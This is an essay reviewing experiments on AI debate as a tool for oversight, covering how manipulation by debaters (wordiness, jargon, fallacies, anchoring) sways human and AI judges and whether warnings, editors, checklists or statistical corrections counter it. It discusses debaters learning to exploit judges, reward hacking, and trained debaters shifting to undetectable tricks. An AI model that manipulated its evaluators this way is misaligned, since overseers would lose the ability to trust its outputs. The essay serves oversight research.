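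An accurate accusation can also mislead the judge. The correct answer to a question about reactor design may need technical language. An opponent could truthfully point out that the speaker used a lot of it, and the judge might then wrongly discount the answer.

### Four manipulations in detective stories

Liu and colleagues measured how far manipulation moves verdicts when nobody points it out. They had AI models debate four detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its case and replied to the other.

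The researchers then had one side's case and reply rewritten in one of four styles, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. The rewritten speeches were wordier, used technical or legal jargon, relied on a logical fallacy such as a false choice between two options, or kept returning to facts from the opening to frame everything else (anchoring). Each style appeared equally often on the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so a judge swayed by the style could still choose the right suspect.

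With two versions of each combination, there were 64 manipulated debates and four clean ones. Each of the 369 judges read one debate without seeing the story. They chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit, and earned an extra 50 cents if they were right. The table shows how often they chose the side that spoke first.

| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
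| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the difference between the last two rows. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness. None was significant by itself, and with about 75 judges for each style, the experiment was too small to show which worked best.

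The effect of manipulation may depend heavily on which speaker uses it. Compared with the clean debates, the first speaker lost 21 points when the second speaker used manipulation, but gained nothing from using it. Part of this difference could be chance, since only 72 people judged clean debates. But most judges already favoured the first speaker, who may have had less to gain. If the effect does differ between speakers, an accuser who told the judge its average size would mislead her whichever speaker had used manipulation.

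Liu and colleagues think judges favoured the first speaker because of the speaking order. However, the same suspect was accused first in every version of a given story. With only four stories, those suspects may simply have looked guiltier.

Some of the 8.6 points may not be due to manipulation in the strict sense. The researchers made speeches wordier by adding another supporting reason, and a judge who finds two reasons better than one isn't necessarily being swayed by length. They also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The result therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on some other judge. This selection is a fair model of a debater in training, which keeps whatever wins, but untested jargon may well move people less.

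### How little a report of bias reveals

After the verdict, the judges answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might sway a judge. In manipulated debates, 55.2% said they had noticed bias, compared with 48.6% in clean debates.

Judges were therefore only 1.14 times as likely to report bias in a manipulated debate as in a clean one. If half of all debates are manipulated, a report of bias raises the chance that the debate was manipulated from 50% to 53%, and a report of no bias lowers it to 47%. The judges scored 0.17 on d′, a measure of how well they told manipulated debates from clean ones. Guessing gives 0, and a difference this small could be due to chance. The hypothetical grant reviewer, whose suspicions were a poor guide to which applications had been polished, scored 0.59.

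Judges also had trouble saying where the bias was. Of the 164 who reported bias in a manipulated debate, 88 (54%) named the manipulated side. Those 88 were 29.6% of everyone who read a manipulated debate. The remaining 76 named the other side, named both or neither, or were unsure, and the published results don't separate these answers.

Wordiness was the easiest manipulation to recognise. When it was used, 15 of the 25 judges who had named the right side also picked wordiness from a list of descriptions. Across the other three styles, 18 of 63 picked the right description, close to the one in four expected from guessing among the four styles. Judges who said they were familiar with the type of bias in their debate followed it just as often as those who did not.

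These figures are the closest available evidence on false accusations. About half the judges thought they had seen bias in the clean debates, even though nobody had made an accusation. A debater who made a false accusation would find many judges ready to agree.

One judge's explanation shows how an ordinary reason can mask the effect of a manipulation. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a suit with large pockets. The judge read a debate in which the wordy side accused the colonel, and found that side more persuasive because it pointed out the pockets. The story did mention the pockets, but the judge could not have known whether the argument would have seemed as strong in fewer words.

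### Judges who named the manipulated side

The 88 judges who named the manipulated side chose it 47.7% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the rest. Without manipulation, the figure should be about 50%, because the researchers manipulated each side equally often. These judges seem to have noticed the manipulation and corrected for it almost exactly.

This is doubtful because judges answered the questions about bias only after giving their verdict, so rejecting a side may have led them to call it biased. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, 46 of the 61 judges (75%) who reported bias and had voted against the manipulated side named that side as the biased one, compared with 42 of the 103 (41%) who reported bias and had voted for it. Judges would produce this pattern if noticing the manipulation made them reject the side, but also if they blamed whichever side they had already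 rejected, as Nisbett and Wilson's students blamed the accent of a teacher they disliked.

Judges who suspected bias somewhere in the debate, whether or not they could say where, did not resist the manipulation more often than those who suspected none. They chose the manipulated side 62.8% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the unsuspecting judges, though this difference could be due to chance.

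Naming the manipulated side didn't make judges more accurate either. Judges who were told were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who weren't. The design made any other result unlikely, so this is weak evidence that correction failed. The manipulated side was correct in half the debates, so judges who moved away from it gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. Even a perfect correction would only have restored the verdicts judges gave in debates without manipulation, and those were right 51% of the time.

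Whether correcting for manipulation improves accuracy therefore depends on who manipulates. If debaters defending false answers manipulate more often, because they have fewer legitimate arguments, correcting for it will on average move the judge towards the truth. If training teaches both sides to manipulate equally, correcting for it will improve her accuracy little, though her verdicts may reward manipulation less.

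These debates don't test whether an honest opponent would expose manipulation. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never mentioned the jargon or the fallacy. They also didn't mention bias before the verdict, so as not to put judges on their guard. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much manipulation influenced judges who had received no warning.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

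*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is less encouraging than its title suggests, because Carro and colleagues use "correct" in its ordinary sense of replacing a wrong answer with a right one. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. People chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and then chose again.

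Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which defended either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

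The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, which left more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far enough above the adviser group's to rule out chance. Two other groups in the 507-person study also answered the same question before and after reading a debate, prior to discussing it with others. Across all 324 people who did this, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This smaller gain is more reliable, since 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one.

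Replacing a mistaken belief requires much less than meeting Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a biased judgment. Suppose a judge believes that nobody has ever built a working supersonic passenger aircraft, and one debater tells her that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. If she accepts this, she can drop her old belief without knowing where it came from or how strongly it affected her. Her situation is more like the example of the colleague who points out missing cases in a comparison than that of the critic who can't stop a wine's price from affecting its taste.

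Manipulation is different because it comes with the arguments themselves. A judge cannot learn from facts about Concorde how much a confident tone has swayed her. Carro and colleagues did not instruct their debaters to manipulate, and the 100-word limit on each speech left little room for wordiness. Their results suggest that the facts in a debate can outweigh the persuasive force of a false argument when neither side is trying especially hard to exploit the judge.

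Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in these debates. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after reading were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confident judges of manipulated debates were somewhat more likely to have chosen the manipulated side. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to manipulation. If manipulation raises both confidence and error, however, supervisors could not rely on a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to trust.

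Debates helped AI judges less, which Carro and colleagues chose to be weaker than the debaters. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after the debate if the belief was true and slightly less accurate if it was false, though both changes could be due to chance. Given the same kind of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%.

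Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, and their wrong answers often came from the beliefs they had been told to hold. If this explanation is right, it is not encouraging for correcting manipulation, where the judge lacks information about her own reaction to the debate rather than about its subject.

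### Several judges instead of one

Judges who notice different weaknesses in an argument might compensate for what the others miss. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel, and they cite a theoretical paper in which Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury could be harder to exploit than a single judge.

They first sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The people in these groups had not voted together, and many came from the experiments already described, so this is not independent evidence that debate works. The 19-point gain is also roughly what majority voting would produce from the individual gains. The same people improved by 13 points individually, and if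 three independent judges each go from 48% to 61%, their majority goes from 47% to 66%.

In one experiment, small groups of people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, which did not improve their accuracy. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Accuracy among people who deliberated with two AI models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

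AI judges on panels tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and with seven different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different demographic personas, so either the personas or the mixture of models could explain the improvement.

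Majority voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but a successful manipulation leads many judges to make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues' judges chose the manipulated side 58.6% of the time. If each member of a panel independently chose that side at the same rate, a three-judge panel would choose it by majority vote 62.8% of the time, and a seven-judge panel 68.3%. A panel would reduce the effect only if its members were susceptible to different manipulations, or if at least one of them noticed the manipulation and convinced the others.

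### When the debater adapts

Pointing out a manipulation can change what the manipulator does next. Researchers have studied this in human advisers with a conflict of interest, such as a broker who earns a commission on the fund he recommends. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict to the client. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

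Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can backfire. People who knew about the conflict generally discounted the advice too little. Disclosure could also lead advisers to exaggerate more, partly because they felt exaggerating was more acceptable once the client had been warned, and partly to offset the discount they expected. The same researchers examined both motives further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

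Suppose an adviser overstates the value of a house by £10,000 and the client believes him. After disclosure, he overstates it by £16,000 and the client takes off £4,000. She has corrected in the right direction but is £2,000 further from the truth than she was without the warning.

Something similar can happen with an AI debater even if it doesn't feel entitled to exaggerate, because training reinforces whatever wins. If judges lower their rating of a speech by a fixed amount whenever the opponent alleges manipulation, a debater who expects to be accused anyway loses nothing by manipulating more. If the deduction grows with the manipulation but is always smaller than what the manipulation added, manipulating more still helps the debater. Judges remove the incentive only if they deduct at least as much as the manipulation added.

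If judges correct too little for manipulation, debaters gain by manipulating. But the more judges mark down a debater on an accusation alone, the more the opponent gains from a false accusation, even if the same markdown would be right for a true one. Judges can avoid this only by correcting for manipulation they have confirmed themselves, and the judges in Liu and colleagues' study could confirm very little. Debaters could also switch from a manipulation that judges have learned to recognise, such as wordiness, to one they haven't.

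*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. Disclosure could reduce people's trust in the advice and yet increase the pressure to follow it, if they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. That pressure should be weaker in an AI debate, because the judge has little reason to feel obliged to an AI model, especially when a second model argues for the opposite verdict.

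Competition between the debaters may also help. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the advisers in their paper had reputations to protect. A debater has no reputation to lose unless someone later finds out which answer was right, and debate is meant for questions where that is difficult.

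Experiments on disclosure have also had conflicting results. Cain and Banker (2020) write in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories where the experimenters make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An accusation that a debater has used too much jargon is rarely that clear.

Evidence from training AI debaters is still limited and mixed. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the debaters learned to exploit their judge. But Carro and colleagues also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what the task intends.

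### The experiment that is needed

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues mention an experiment that warned randomly chosen debate judges about manipulation. There may not be one yet, though it would not be hard to design.

The researchers would start with questions that judges answer clearly better than chance, perhaps 70% correctly, when the debate contains no manipulation. In Liu and colleagues' stories, accuracy was already so close to 50% that a harmful warning could hardly have lowered it. The researchers would then prepare three versions of each debate: one without manipulation, one with manipulation on the correct side, and one with manipulation on the incorrect side.

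In each version, the opponent would be randomly assigned either to accuse the other side of manipulation or to spend the same number of words on something neutral. Otherwise, the accuser would have less space for arguments, and the two groups of judges would differ in more than the warning. Every accusation in the clean debates would be false, so these debates would show how much harm a false accusation does. Some judges could also learn how far the same manipulation had moved earlier judges, which would give them an estimate of the size of its effect that an ordinary accusation leaves out.

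Judges would give a verdict and rate how strongly they lean, because a verdict alone can't show whether a correction went slightly or much too far. Some days earlier, they could answer a questionnaire about how much they think jargon or length affects people. The flexible correction model predicts that those who expect a large effect will correct more, even when the accusation is false.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose manipulation moves verdicts by 8.6 points when nobody mentions it and by 4.3 when the opponent does. If each person judged one debate, a study would need about 2,000 judges of manipulated debates with an accusation and another 2,000 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If an accusation removed the whole effect, about 500 in each group would be enough. Liu and colleagues had 297 judges of manipulated debates in total.

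Such an experiment would still use debaters that had never debated before a warned judge. A second stage would train debaters on the verdicts of warned judges, let them freely manipulate and accuse each other of manipulation, and then measure accuracy again with new judges.

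## What can be done instead of asking the judge to correct?

Wilson and Brekke advised people to avoid an unwanted influence where they can, because avoiding it is safer than correcting for it afterwards. Someone who is never exposed to the influence doesn't have to notice it, want to remove it, estimate its size or be able to adjust for it.

Wilson, Gilbert and Wheatley (1998) distinguished five ways people try to protect their minds from an influence, a subject Wilson and colleagues returned to in a 2002 chapter. People can avoid the influence, prepare for it, resist it as it arrives, undo it afterwards, or try to stop it from affecting what they do. They tend to trust resisting and undoing too much. Undoing can fail, as it did for Gilbert's distracted readers of crime reports.

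### Keeping the manipulation from the judge

In an AI debate, an editor could remove or rewrite manipulative passages before the judge reads them. The judge would then not need to meet any of Wilson and Brekke's four conditions. The editor would still have to recognise the manipulation, but would not need to know how much it affects a verdict.

Formatting is the easiest influence to remove before the judge sees the answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting like headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the formatted answer more often, by 40 to 76 percentage points. Two human annotators who saw some of the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. A program that converts every answer to plain text would stop this preference from affecting the judgment, and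 nobody would have to decide what counts as manipulation.

Jargon is harder to remove, but an editor could in principle reverse the rewriting that Liu and colleagues used to add it. Wordiness is harder still, because an editor who shortens a speech may have to decide whether to keep a supporting reason. Removing a fallacy may leave no argument at all.

An editor who decides which reasons the judge sees also decides part of the verdict. Even a change of tone can affect the verdict a great deal. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which are AI judges that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Lukassen and colleagues note that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.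 An editor removing emotion could damage an argument in the same way, by accident or on purpose.

Neither debater can be the editor, because the opponent would gain by cutting good arguments along with the tricks, and the author would gain by keeping both. A separate AI system need not have a stake in who wins, but it may miss the manipulation or have the same weaknesses as the judge. The designers could limit its power by making it apply the same rules to both speeches and letting each debater object when an edit changes their meaning. People who are not judging the debate could also compare a sample of the edited speeches with the originals. Some court cases lack this separation between editor and judge, because the same judge rules on the evidence and then decides the case.

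I know of no experiment that tested an editor in an AI debate. The closest evidence comes from Smith and colleagues, who tagged a chatbot's manipulative replies but left them in place. The tags greatly reduced the chatbot's influence but did not affect how confident people were in their final beliefs. However, the tagging tool relied on the chatbot's own plan, which an editor would not see.

### Training the judge

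Training can make people aware of a bias before they encounter it, and training with feedback can also teach them its direction and rough size. They still need the motivation and ability to apply what they learned.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two kinds of training for an American intelligence research agency. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game that took about an hour. The video explained three biases and suggested ways to counter them, such as considering alternative explanations. The game also made players commit the biases, gave them feedback on how biased they had been and let them practice more.

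In one experiment, 243 people learned about confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the habit of explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances. In another, 238 people learned about anchoring, the assumption that others think as we do, and judging probability by resemblance. Everyone took a test before the training and another straight afterwards, and those who came back took a third after 8 or 12 weeks. The table shows how much their bias scores fell, with the effect size *d* in brackets. *d* is the improvement relative to how much scores vary, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

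| Experiment and training | Straight after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias and others, game | 46% (1.68) | 35% (1.11) |
| Confirmation bias and others, video | 19% (0.69) | 20% (0.66) |
| Anchoring and others, game | 32% (1.74) | 24% (1.16) |
| Anchoring and others, video | 26% (1.75) | 19% (1.07) |

These are large effects for a single session, but neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. About a fifth of the participants also missed the follow-up. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, addressed the first problem by testing the anchoring game and video again in an experiment with 277 people, some of whom took a five-minute break between tests instead of training. Another group watched a live copy of someone else's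 screen as that person played, and even this reduced bias more than practice on the tests did.

Debate judges won't meet the exercises from the game, so for them it matters more whether the benefit extends to new problems. The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test. Eight weeks later, players were still less biased on the three it had not taught (*d* = 0.65). Yoon and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge as evidence that training improves decisions outside the laboratory.

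Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, are more cautious. They report that people can apply statistical principles they have learned to new subjects, but that this tends to fade within weeks. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well, yet experts like them are as overconfident as anyone else on other topics. Soll and colleagues think training works best when it covers a specific task that people will perform soon afterwards, and perhaps repeatedly.

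Learning to recognise a bias is also different from learning to resist it. In the first 2015 experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising biases and those who had played the game scored 59, but the players' own judgments were less biased. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a similar gap between flagging a chatbot's manipulation and resisting it.

A course for debate judges would therefore need practice debates with known answers, feedback after each verdict, and each manipulation used as often for the correct side as for the incorrect one. If jargon always accompanied the wrong answer, judges would learn to reject whoever used it, much as players of Bad News came to distrust true headlines. Morewedge and colleagues' scores would not easily reveal such overcorrection, because they ranged from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all biased answers).

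### Scoring the evidence before the verdict

A judge can be required to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner. She then follows the same steps in every debate, whether or not she suspects manipulation. It matters less whether she is aware of a bias, and she doesn't have to estimate its size, though she still has to follow the steps properly.

Checklists help partly because people overlook things they would consider important. Soll and colleagues describe a study in which business students listed their objectives for choosing a summer internship. When the students later saw a full list, they ticked 15 objectives on average, but they had thought of only about half of these themselves. In many fields, formulas that simply add up the relevant ratings predict outcomes better than experts do. But errors in the ratings carry over into the formula's result,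 and a judge impressed by jargon may rate the evidence too highly as well.

Liu and colleagues suggest that debate judges assess evidence, logic and replies before voting, but they have not tested this. They note that similar measures have made court judges' decisions more consistent, though not necessarily less biased. They also found that, among judges who gave reasons for their verdict, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A checklist could direct all judges to such evidence. This might have helped in the story of the diamond necklace, where 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, however, 63% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of the others.

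Soumik tested several procedures for AI judges by measuring how often the judges agreed with human preferences on 400 pairs of answers. One was a rubric with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and another was a prompt to reason step by step. A third combined the two, ran the comparison in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. The combination raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gains for the other three models were smaller and less certain. The rubric alone produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the combination's gain may have come from declaring more ties, since ties counted as correct when the human label was a tie.

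Soumik let the models choose a winner regardless of their own scores. In one version of their test, Lukassen and colleagues prevented this by asking typed decision models a separate question about each of six criteria and averaging the answers. Average bias rose slightly in six of the eight models, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The irrelevant features presumably affected the answers about each criterion, just as students' dislike of a teacher affected their ratings of his accent.

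Reversing the order of the answers works better because it doesn't depend on the judge. If a model judges both orders and the designers average its two probabilities, each answer has been in each position once, so any preference for a position cancels out. This changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Debate designers could do the same with people by having half the judges read each order. The effect of jargon doesn't cancel out, because the jargon stays with the same debater in either order.

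### Correcting the verdicts statistically

Designers can also adjust the judges' verdicts afterwards, so that the judges don't have to meet any of the four conditions. The designers have to know about the manipulation and measure its effect, but the adjustment is only arithmetic.

To measure the effect, they run test debates in which the manipulation is sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Log-odds are convenient for this. If a share *p* of judges choose the first speaker, the log-odds are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is 0 when the judges are evenly split. Suppose the log-odds are α without manipulation, and manipulation shifts them by β towards whoever uses it. They are then α + β when the first speaker manipulates and α − β when the second does. Half the difference between these is β, regardless of the first speaker's initial advantage α.

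In Liu and colleagues' debates, the two shares were 66.9% and 49.7%, which give log-odds of 0.70 and −0.01 and a β of about 0.36. Their statistical model, which also used the clean debates, gives an estimate of 0.366. The designers can calculate β without knowing which answers were right.

Suppose 100 judges read a new debate in which the first speaker manipulates, and 55 of them choose him. The log-odds are ln(55/45) = 0.20. Subtracting 0.366 gives −0.17, or 46%, so the second speaker wins. Under this rule, a debater who manipulates needs 60 votes out of 100 instead of 51. The subtraction also works for a single judge, provided the judge states a probability instead of only naming a winner.

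The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.13 to 0.60. At the lower end, the first speaker's corrected share would be 52% and he would still win, while at the upper end it would be 40%. The average, 0.366, may also be wrong for both speakers. If the designers subtract it when the first speaker manipulates, his share falls from 66.9% to 58%, further from the 70.8% he received in clean debates, though this could be chance.

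A larger experiment would reduce these problems, but it wouldn't tell the designers who is manipulating in a new debate. Suppose one side always manipulates and the designers identify it correctly with probability *g*. Subtracting the full β from the side they suspect removes the bias if they are right and doubles it if they are wrong. The mean squared error is then 4(1 − *g*)β², compared with β² if they do nothing, so a full correction helps only if *g* is above 75%. If they are right 60% of the time, the best they can do is subtract a fifth of β, which lowers the mean squared error by only 4%. If they are guessing, they should leave the verdicts unchanged. Liu and colleagues' judges seldom named the manipulated side correctly.

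The estimate also covers only the manipulations that the designers measured. A debater trained on corrected verdicts gains nothing from a trick worth 0.366, so training would favour tricks with a larger effect. If the debater finds one worth 0.8, the old correction leaves a bias of 0.434, which is larger than the original. Training would also favour manipulations that the designers can't detect. The designers would have to keep remeasuring the bias with new debaters, and the correction would always be somewhat out of date.

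AI judges are cheaper to test repeatedly than human judges, but a correction measured with one prompt may be wrong for another. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt changed the size of a bias in AI models but did not remove it.

### AI judges told to ignore a bias

Designers can also warn an AI judge in its instructions, much as a court tells jurors to disregard something. But they can't rely on the judge's explanations to find out whether it needs the warning. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI judges favoured answers labelled as recent or as written by a human, but never mentioned the labels in their reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that some models often mentioned an author's education when it affected their verdicts, while almost none mentioned the author's age.

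Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of warnings in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They tested three AI judges for seven biases on pairs of answers, using 500 examples of each bias. In one condition, the instructions named the bias in advance and described its direction but not its size. In another, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for that bias and judged again. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer when the wrong one came with invented academic citations.

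| Judge | No warning | Warned in advance | Reviewed its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning fixed 62 of the 106 cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong without it, though the totals imply that it also turned about three right answers into wrong ones. The remaining errors look like undercorrection, but some might have occurred without any citations. Reviewing the verdict fixed only 28. Typically the model noted that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. A review prompt that mentioned "any systematic bias" instead of naming this one produced a net gain of only about 10 cases.

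Warnings helped less with the other biases, where the judges were mostly more accurate already. With a warning, accuracy rose in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, stayed the same in one, and fell by at most 1.8 points in seven. Warning the judges about impressive formatting made all three very slightly less accurate. Reviewing the verdict raised accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations.

These results can't rule out overcorrection. In the tests of citations, confident wording and formatting, Yin and colleagues always put the suspicious feature on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation, however good, would have scored 100% on the citation test.

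Lukassen and colleagues also put several such features on the better answer. They told every judge to ignore the order, length and names of the answers. Five language models from 2026 hardly reacted to order. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question unchanged, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models. But all five were biased against padding and chose the better answer less often when it was padded. If the researchers had padded only the worse answers, this bias would have looked like good judgment.

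That result resembles overcorrection for length, but the instruction may not have caused it. All eight typed decision models received the same instruction about order and still changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. The newer language models may have judged padded answers less favorably even without the instruction. Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter answers without any warning, while Llama 3.3-70B clearly favored longer ones. A warning against favoring length would push Llama in the right direction but push Claude further toward short answers.

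Other studies of AI models give little reason to trust such instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found no prompt that reduced social biases consistently across models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), a prompt against bias had small, mixed effects on how a Llama model rated speakers of different American dialects. When *Self-Debias* (2026) made models begin their reasoning with a stereotype, the models showed signs of reconsidering in 12% to 33% of cases, but often failed to correct the answer.

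To find out whether an instruction makes an AI judge overcorrect, researchers would have to test the judge with and without the instruction, both when the better answer has a given feature and when the worse one does. Yin and colleagues compared judges with and without the instruction, but in their three new tests they didn't vary which answer had the feature. Lukassen and colleagues did vary this, but they gave every judge the instruction.
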